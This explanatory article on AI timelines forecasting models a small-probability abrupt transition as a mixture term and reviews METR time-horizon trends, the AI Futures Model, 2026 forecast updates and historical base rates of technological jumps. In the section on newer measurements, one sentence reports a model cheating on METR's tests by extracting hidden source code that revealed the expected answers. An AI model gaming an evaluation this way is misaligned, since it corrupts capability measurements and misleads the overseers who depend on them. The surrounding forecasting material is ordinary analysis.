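# AI timelines forecasts that include a small probability of an abrupt transition

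## What an AI timelines distribution is, and what the extra term adds

An AI timelines forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. Forecasters usually fit a curve to the past growth of something measurable, such as the computing power used to train an AI system, and estimate when the curve will reach the level the milestone seems to require. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this with the amount by which AI speeds up coding, assuming that the speed-up's doubling time stays constant.

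A curve of this kind gives very little probability to an early date. If it puts the milestone ten years away, an error in the growth rate might bring the date forward to year five, but probably not to next year. Yet few forecasters would call next year impossible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict the breakthroughs or plateaus that would change the trajectory. Looser kinds of extrapolation have the same weakness. Epoch AI, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites a 2013 prediction that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, which later developments in the field overturned.

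One remedy is to keep the trend-based forecast and add a second term, with a small weight, for an abrupt transition. Such a transition achieves in a short time what the earlier trend would have taken many years to achieve. An example with invented numbers is used throughout. Its central component assumes no abrupt transition, and has a median of 10 years from now and an 80% interval of 4 to 25 years. Under this component alone, the probability of reaching the milestone in the coming year is 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,600. The abrupt component, in which an abrupt transition brings the milestone, has a weight of 5% and a mean arrival time of 5 years from now.

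### Reading a timelines distribution

Let T be the time from now until the milestone. The timelines distribution is the cumulative function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. F never decreases as t grows, but it need not reach 1. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that nobody ever reaches the milestone, F levels off at 0.9. The example leaves out this possibility to keep the arithmetic short.

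The central component of the example is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of T follows the familiar bell curve:

F_central(t) = Φ( ln(t/10) / 0.715 )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The figure 0.715 sets the spread. It is ln 2.5 divided by 1.28, where 2.5 is the factor by which both 4 and 25 differ from the median, and 1.28 is the point below which 90% of a standard normal distribution lies. The formula gives a probability of 17% at five years.

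A quantile is the date by which a stated share of the probability has accumulated. The central component has a 10% quantile of 4 years and a 50% quantile, or median, of 10 years. The mode, the single most likely date, differs from the median. In the example it is about 6 years, when only 24% of the probability has accumulated. Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes a forecast by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that peaks in 2028, although Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

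The 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Forecasters often call it a "confidence interval", but strictly it is a credible interval, which describes what a person or group believes. A procedure yields 80% confidence intervals if, over many repeated samples, 80% of the intervals it produces contain the fixed true value, and nobody can resample the arrival of a milestone that happens once. Ord uses the interval in the credible sense when he recommends it for expressing the range of dates that someone finds credible. He also notes that a forecaster with such an interval expects a 1 in 5 chance of a date outside it. The accuracy of that figure depends on the forecaster's judgement, since it isn't derived from sampling theory.

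The interval also doesn't show how the probability outside it is spread. In the example, 10% falls in the first four years, with more than half of that in the fourth. Another forecaster could give the same interval of 4 to 25 years but put much of the early 10% on next year.

For that reason it helps to use the hazard rate, which works date by date. It is the probability per unit of time that the milestone arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived yet. The formula is h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where f(t) is the density, or the slope of F at t. The central component's hazard rate starts near zero and reaches about 8% a year at year five. Forecasters can also condition on non-arrival over longer periods. One model in an Epoch AI review of older forecasts focused on the probability of transformative AI by 2036, given that none had arrived by 2020.

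### The mixture formula

A weighted average of two cumulative functions joins the components:

F(t) = (1 − p) · F_central(t) + p · F_abrupt(t)

Statisticians call the result a mixture. Its inputs are the weight p, the central distribution and the abrupt distribution. In the example, p is 0.05 and the abrupt dates follow an exponential distribution, F_abrupt(t) = 1 − e^(−t/5), with a constant hazard rate of 20% a year.

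The formula applies the law of total probability, which fixes what each input means. F_central(t) is the probability of arrival by t if no abrupt transition brings the milestone, and F_abrupt(t) is the same probability if one does. The weight p is the probability that an abrupt transition ever brings the milestone, not an annual rate or the probability of a jump by a particular year. The difference is easy to miss in conversation. Someone who sees a 5% chance of an abrupt arrival within five years is giving a value for p · F_abrupt(5). With the example's exponential distribution of arrival dates, F_abrupt(5) is 0.632, so p is 0.05 / 0.632, or about 7.9%.

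| Years from now | F_central | F_abrupt | Mixture F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 18.1% | 0.97% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 33.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 45.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 63.2% | 18.9% |

Within one year, the mixture gives about fifteen times the probability of the central component alone, and about 94% of that probability comes from the abrupt term. By year five, the two forecasts differ by little more than two percentage points, and the median moves only slightly. At the very start, the central component contributes almost nothing to the mixture's hazard rate, which is 5% of 20%, or 1% a year.

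Forecasters already use mixtures for a different purpose. Epoch AI combined five model-based forecasts into a weighted average of their probabilities, with weights that reflected how far its staff trusted each model, and Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than a mixture of three experts' views. Those weights express doubt about whose forecast is right. The weight p, by contrast, expresses doubt about which of two courses events will take, and a forecaster with complete faith in the central model of smooth progress would still need it. (A race model, in which both routes run at once and the earlier arrival counts, joins the parts differently.)

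An added term may also address a complaint about the lognormal. In a forum thread about artificial general intelligence (AGI), *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI timelines?*, one respondent called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are too small at both ends, and another proposed a mixture of lognormals. These are opinions without supporting data. The exponential term in the example thickens the early tail but barely changes the late one.

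The same formula appears in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when their assumptions are slightly wrong, as the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The textbook section *Robust estimators* gives a version in which a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the distribution that the statistician assumes, and a share ε, below one half, comes from an arbitrary other distribution. Robust statistics tries to keep the contamination from distorting an estimate of the main distribution, whereas a timelines forecaster wants to include the unusual cases because they are part of the answer.

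Suppose a forecaster gives the abrupt component a weight of 5% but leaves its distribution over dates arbitrary. F_abrupt(t) can then be anything from 0 to 1, so F(t) lies between (1 − p) · F_central(t) and that value plus p. For year two, this gives a range from 1.2% to 6.2%. A weight without dates therefore leaves the near-term probability quite uncertain, and the near term is where the extra term changes the forecast most.

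### Jumps, steep growth and takeoff

Discussions of sudden AI progress often mix several things that belong in different parts of the formula. The extra term is for abrupt jumps, which are departures from a trend and can be measured in years of progress on that trend. For example, an AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A single new system that multiplied it by 32 would bring five doublings at once, or nearly three years of progress on that trend. The same jump would be only 20 months of progress on a trend that doubled every four months. The size of a jump therefore depends on which trend the forecaster had assumed beforehand.

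Growth can also be very fast without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on a model by Tom Davidson, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Such growth belongs in the central component, as long as the curve there allows for it.

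In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A forecaster who extrapolates a plain exponential will see such growth as a break in the trend and may want the abrupt term to cover it. That is defensible, but the forecaster must then leave it out of the central component to avoid counting the same possibility twice. To check for this, the forecaster can look at whether the central component already gives probability to the early dates that such growth would produce. Mathematical continuity is not a reliable test, because a continuous curve can rise so steeply that it looks like a jump in calendar time.

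Takeoff usually refers to what happens after AI has reached human level. Sarma and colleagues set out two definitions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, measures the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI and calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. The definitions give different results if capabilities grow rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them.

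On either definition, takeoff does not change the date of human-level AI. Smooth progress could reach that level in ten years and, within weeks, set off an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A jump could also bring human-level AI next year, followed by a long period of slow improvement. If the forecaster instead picks superintelligence as the milestone, takeoff happens before the milestone, and F(t) has to account for its speed.

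### Why the milestone comes first

The same event can therefore be a jump for one milestone but not for another, so the forecaster has to fix the milestone before choosing a weight. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed operationally, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though user counts are a poor measure of how much firms have reorganized their work around a tool.

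Test scores are even further removed from economic effect. Some jumps in scores come from the scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that apparently sudden gains in ability became smooth when they replaced pass-or-fail accuracy with a finer measure. A real jump in capability may also not affect the economy for a while. In the discussion of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, one commenter expects that, if AI arrives soon and improves through software alone, very superhuman systems would come before annual world economic growth of, say, 25%. The commenter is not very confident of this, but the scenario is coherent, and it would count as an abrupt transition for a capability milestone but not, at least at first, for an economic one.

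People disagree about how precisely to define the milestone. Ord forecasts when AI will cause civilisation-scale changes, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that people will argue for years over whether such a threshold has passed. Ord replied that precise definitions have drawbacks too. If the milestone is the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast can depend on the last 1%, which employers may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

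A vague milestone is a particular problem for the mixture formula because the two components can end up referring to different milestones without anyone noticing. A forecaster might take the central dates from a model of economic automation and the 5% from a hunch about a laboratory breakthrough. The hunch may be right about the laboratory, but if firms would still need years to put the new systems to work, a forecast of the economic milestone should give the abrupt component a smaller weight or later dates.

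## The central estimate when progress stays smooth

To build the central component, a forecaster picks a measured trend and decides what level of it counts as the milestone. The forecaster then puts probability distributions on the growth rate and the required level, simulates many futures, and takes the quantiles of the simulated dates.

Forecasters most often use the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it is expected to succeed 50% of the time. METR estimates this by timing people on a set of software tasks, recording how often the model succeeds at each, and fitting a curve of success against task length. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

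Suppose a forecaster decides that AI can do AI research unaided once its horizon reaches six years of full-time work, or roughly 12,000 hours. A 12-hour horizon reaches 12,288 hours after ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that takes 40 months, which leads to June 2029.

Neither input is known that well. The forecaster might give the doubling time a lognormal distribution with a median of four months and an 80% interval of two to eight months, and the number of doublings a lognormal with a median of 10 and an 80% interval of 5 to 20. Each simulated future draws one value of each and multiplies them, so a draw of seven doublings at three months each gives 21 months. The median is still 40 months, but the 80% interval now runs from 15 months to almost nine years. (The product of two independent lognormals is itself lognormal, so this case needs no computer. Realistic models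 do.)

### Which stretch of the trend to extend

METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days for models released since 2019. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its table gave much shorter doubling times for recent models (METR, 2026).

| Trend used | Doubling time | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 5.7 years |
| Since 2023 (January 2026 table) | 131 days | 3.6 years |
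| Since 2024 (January 2026 table) | 89 days | 2.4 years |

The recent figures are the better guide if whatever changed in 2024 lasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, argues that it probably won't. It estimates the current pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and they can't keep up that rate once it takes a sizeable share of their computing power. The post therefore predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027.

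A forecast can allow for this doubt and still be too low. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the long-run trend to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster pace was real. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and her forecast looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

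The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a span of 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the starting point alone is uncertain by more than a year. The newest models fail too few of the tasks for METR to find their limits, and METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

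Newer measurements have not settled the matter. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, such as when the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

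Other critics object to the tasks rather than the noise. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that extrapolations of the METR trend greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening. Part of his evidence comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

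As a rough check, a logistic curve through the two October points crosses 50% at a little over two hours, less than a fifth of the horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. That gap is about two and a half doublings, or a ten-month delay if each doubling takes four months. The growth rate matters more, because an error there affects every later doubling. Near the observed success rates, the March and October curves give a doubling time of three to five months, about as fast as METR's trend. At 80% success, however, the same curves give a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially so far from the data, but Naam also finds slow growth at the 80% level. The forecaster therefore has to decide how reliable an AI researcher must be before the milestone counts as reached.

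### The AI Futures Model

The hand calculation assumes that the doubling time never changes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets it change as AI takes over more of the research. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. The model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute the first milestone requires. It then projects computing power, research staff and their productivity to estimate when a leading company will have that much.

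The model has three stages:

- The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
- The third is the intelligence explosion, which may or may not continue quickly to superintelligence.

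A forecast of coding automation needs only the first stage, whereas a forecast of AI research without human help needs the second as well.

During the first stage, three factors change the time-horizon trend. Growth in computing power and staff is likely to slow, which delays the milestone. AI's own contribution to research brings it forward, as does superexponential growth in the horizon. The modellers include superexponential growth for a theoretical reason: an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, mostly because the earlier version overstated how much partial automation would speed up research.

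The superexponential assumption has a large effect. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model reaches an Automated Coder in about 2029. Changing only that assumption to a plain exponential moves the date to 2034, or to 2030 if the exponential doubles every four months, as the recent data suggest. The group's rule of thumb is to expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. By that rule, a trend observed since 2019 can be extrapolated for about seven more years, and one observed only since 2024 for two or three.

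### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected that one parameter governing superexponential growth could move the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to pin that parameter down. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon at all. It consists of two equations:

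S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f(t) = σ( v · [ln(C · S) − ln E] )

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.5 each of those gets twice the labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. In the second equation, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises with effective compute.

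Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the middle of each range, raising f from 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), f would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in late 2031. In the full model, computing power grows more slowly after 2029 while automation speeds up software research, and the simulations give a median in the second half of 2032.

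Three of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, growth can't become superexponential unless the inputs grow that way, and extra output on the tasks that AI can do never makes up for slow human work on the others. Kwa still thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model he built in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on data from before 2025, when AI automated very little research. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that no one has independently validated the field's influential models.

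### How the dates moved during 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

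By August the group wanted a measure that depended less on the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate the coding speed-up factor minus one, which is zero when there is no gain. An increase from 1.5-fold to tenfold, for example, takes this quantity from 0.5 to 9, just over four doublings. The new method made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

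The change in November was much larger. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR had estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Their new dates depend on the research automation already under way continuing to compound.

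Outsiders can't inspect the evidence needed to judge how far to trust this estimate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had reached similar dates by a cruder method in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared events with their scenario *AI 2027* and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at that pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

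### Early probability without a jump

A smooth model can give a substantial probability to a very early date because its inputs are uncertain. In the hand calculation, if ten doublings are needed, they must be exceptionally fast to reach the milestone within a year, and the probability of this is 1.3%. If the number of doublings is also uncertain, a moderately fast pace can be enough when somewhat fewer are needed, such as six doublings at two months each. This raises the probability to 5.8%, even though no simulated future contains a jump.

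This effect depends on how far away the median is. The central component of the running example has almost the same spread on a logarithmic scale, but its median is ten years away, so its probability for the first year is only 0.06%. An abrupt component therefore changes the near-term forecast far more when the central date is distant.

Published distributions are skewed even further toward later dates than a lognormal. In December 2025, after adjusting for possible model errors, AI Futures Project modeller Eli Lifland gave coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A modeller at the project also expects that evidence for later dates could make the forecast less certain by spreading probability over more years in the right tail.

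A critic of the model behind *AI 2027* attributed some of the probability it gives to early dates to its use of a lognormal distribution for doubling times. The critic argued that the lognormal greatly inflates the probability of extremely fast doublings, compared with an inverse Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The inverse Gaussian is a natural candidate for doubling times because it describes how long a quantity with steady growth and random fluctuations takes to reach a fixed level.

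The widest distribution in that model had an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. A lognormal with that interval has a median of 3 months and a mean of 8. Matching an inverse Gaussian to its mean and variance gives the following probabilities:

| Doubling time shorter than | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 months (about a week) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
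| 0.5 months | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| 1 month | 21.6% | 29.5% |

The objection is correct for doubling times of a few days, to which the lognormal gives over twenty times the probability that the inverse Gaussian does. Above about eleven days, the inverse Gaussian gives fast doublings the higher probability. The choice also matters little for the narrower distribution in the hand calculation. With exactly ten doublings needed, switching to an inverse Gaussian lowers the probability of arrival within a year from 1.3% to 1.0%.

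The critic's later complaint, that the distribution was too wide, is more convincing. Both versions give at least a one-in-five chance that capabilities double in under a month. Nothing in the measured trend supports that pace. A forecaster who allows for it has in effect included an abrupt transition in the central component without giving it a separate weight.

### Leaving abrupt transitions out

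The mixture formula requires F_central to be conditional on no abrupt transition. Few published forecasts are conditional in this way, because most forecasters try to allow for everything they think could happen.

Kwa's model comes closest to a smooth-progress estimate, since it excludes superexponential growth unless the inputs produce it. Kwa describes "hitting a wall" as, among other things, nobody making an architectural breakthrough or finding a useful new way to spend resources. His smooth trend therefore includes a regular supply of new methods, as the past trend did. The central estimate should include them too, and exclude only a breakthrough large enough to bring many years of progress at once.

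The AI Futures Model's runs with a plain exponential horizon also come close to a central estimate based on smooth progress, at least for coding automation. The standard runs are harder to classify because their superexponential curve can represent either gradual progress or a jump at an unknown date, and only gradual progress belongs in the central estimate. In a footnote to its description of the model, the AI Futures Project says the horizon might become infinite through a sudden shift instead of smooth superexponential growth. The modellers argue that the cumulative probability would still rise fairly smoothly, because the date of the shift is uncertain.

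The forecasters' overall judgements do not assume smooth progress. In December 2025 Kokotajlo deliberately widened his distribution in both directions, which left about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. Expert surveys and prediction markets usually ask for a date without excluding any route to it. The November 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but they still include abrupt transitions. They also start from a recent break in the trend. Rodriguez describes a line of Anthropic's test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. If that change is real, it has already happened and belongs in the central component. A further break of that kind would count as abrupt only if it brought many years of progress at once.

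## How often abrupt transitions have happened

The central component excludes abrupt transitions, so their probability has to be estimated separately. One way is to use a base rate, the frequency of similar past events. No jump has yet produced an AI that does AI research without human help, so every available base rate counts some other kind of event, such as leaps in the height of buildings or changes in the growth rate of the world economy. These rates range from about 0.02% to 10% a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people chose to count.

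### Jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project that ran until 2020, searched the history of technology for jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. A quantity that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend line has not jumped by this measure.

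The group called a jump "large" if it brought at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend. The second test excludes points that merely fall off a trend line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 trends, and large ones in 15. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps per year, which gives about a 1% chance of one in any ten years. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, around 0.02% a year, because some trends cover thousands of years with poor data.

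In the running example, a jump of ten years would be enough, rather than 100, because the central median is ten years away. The study found 20 robust jumps of at least ten years, 14 of which were also large. Scaling the average rate by 20/14 gives 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over ten years. Including non-robust jumps raises the count to 88, and the same scaling gives 0.6% a year, or 6% over ten years. These estimates are rough, and they differ more than fourfold depending on whether non-robust jumps count.

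The study also gives a figure closer to the weight p. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) interprets this as the chance that a given level of progress arrived in such a jump. That chance is p if the milestone is a level picked at random from the whole course of a trend. It is far higher than 1% because jumps are rare but large. The 14% is less relevant to a milestone that smooth progress will reach in about ten years, since there is little time for a jump to reach it first. It is more relevant to someone who thinks smooth progress might take centuries.

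These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for large jumps in order to learn when they occur. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). The main study treats its rates as a loose upper bound. A random sample of trends would presumably contain fewer jumps, although the researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed a few.

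Another problem with applying the rates to AI is that a "year of progress" is a much bigger step on a fast trend than on a slow one. Before 1945, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years. At that pace, ten years of progress is an improvement of 1.4%. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles 30 times in ten years, growing by a factor of about a billion. Unless jumps tend to be proportionally larger in fast-moving fields, a rate drawn largely from slower trends will overstate the chance of a jump of the same number of years in AI.

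The two AI trends in the study are consistent with this. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had no such jump when the neural network AlexNet made its famous advance in the field's main competition in 2012. But two trends are a very small sample, and the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

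Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. The researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the bombs were so expensive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

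The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship from the 1850s, was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grow linearly or exponentially. But the record sizes of British warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Similarly, a forecast whose central component has superexponential growth already accounts for some jumps.

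Jumps were most common in product features that are not quite what the product is for, such as the size of a ship. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in this group and 0.7 in the others, including non-robust jumps. If AI follows the same pattern, jumps should be more common in the score on a particular test than in AI's contribution to the economy.

Some jumps happen when smooth progress crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Grace adds that anyone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen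 a similar jump with the first intercontinental missile. A forecaster who sees a rival technology approaching a threshold can include the resulting jump, with a date, in the central component.

One example from AI is the 2026 jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that tests how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. Between March and September, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the version of the test software that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, rose at about the same rate as it had since 2024.

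Anyone watching only ARC-AGI-3 would have reported an abrupt transition, but AI Impacts' method can't express that rise as a number of years because the benchmark was new and had no earlier trend. A score near zero also doesn't show how close the systems were to succeeding, so part of the rise may come from the scoring method. The index, by contrast, can hide a real breakthrough that affects only a few of its benchmarks. Neither directly measures progress toward automated AI research, but a narrow advance would move the index less than it would move ARC-AGI-3.

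Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index began growing about 90% faster around April 2024. This change in slope isn't a jump in AI Impacts' sense. A year later the index was about 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, and at that pace it would take 11 years to get ten years ahead.

Sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress may still be a warning of jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, even a jump that falls short of the milestone is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and so an earlier central date.

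### Arguments that AI is a special case

Using a base rate assumes that AI is a typical technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments that AGI is more likely than most technologies to arrive with a sudden jump in progress, and finds none convincing.

One argument for an abrupt transition comes from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes, even though they diverged recently in evolutionary terms and differ mainly in brain size. A modest increase in computing power might therefore bring a huge increase in ability. The reply is that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at physics or engineering. Selection for those skills might have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat worse at them than humans are. Human success may also owe more to language and shared ideas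 than to individual brains.

Intelligence might also depend on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it gains most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have stayed rare. Supporting this argument requires a reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

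Copying software can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it doesn't create one. Some people expect a jump because software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could suddenly run on millions of machines. But if progress up to then had been smooth, those machines would already be running something only slightly worse.

Thresholds are a more promising source of abrupt transitions, as the transatlantic flight suggests. An AI may be worth little while it is slightly worse than a human worker, and a great deal once it is slightly better. AI Impacts' main reply is that if crossing a threshold promises a large reward, developers will spend more and more to cross it, until the cost has used up much of the gain. The technical measure may then jump while value for money does not, which is roughly what the study found for nuclear weapons. This argument about spending is therefore stronger for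 an economic milestone than for a technical one. People also vary in skill, and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks.

The last argument for an abrupt transition is the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts objected that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate events, but said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case. Forecasters now have such models, including the AI Futures Model, and METR has estimated how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the case is stronger than when AI Impacts assessed it. But a central component built from one of these models already includes the feedback, so raising p for the same reason would count it twice.

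AI Impacts wrote this assessment before finishing its historical study, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Grace later concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

### Transitions between modes of economic growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world economic output over two million years. In his preferred version, history consists of three modes, each with its own constant growth rate.

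| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a long, gradual transition that ends when the new mode contributes more to output than the old one. The economy's actual doubling time when Hanson wrote was about 15 years. A simpler version of the model, which adds the modes together, fits the data almost as well but needs an extra mode that starts in 1730 and doubles every 58 years.

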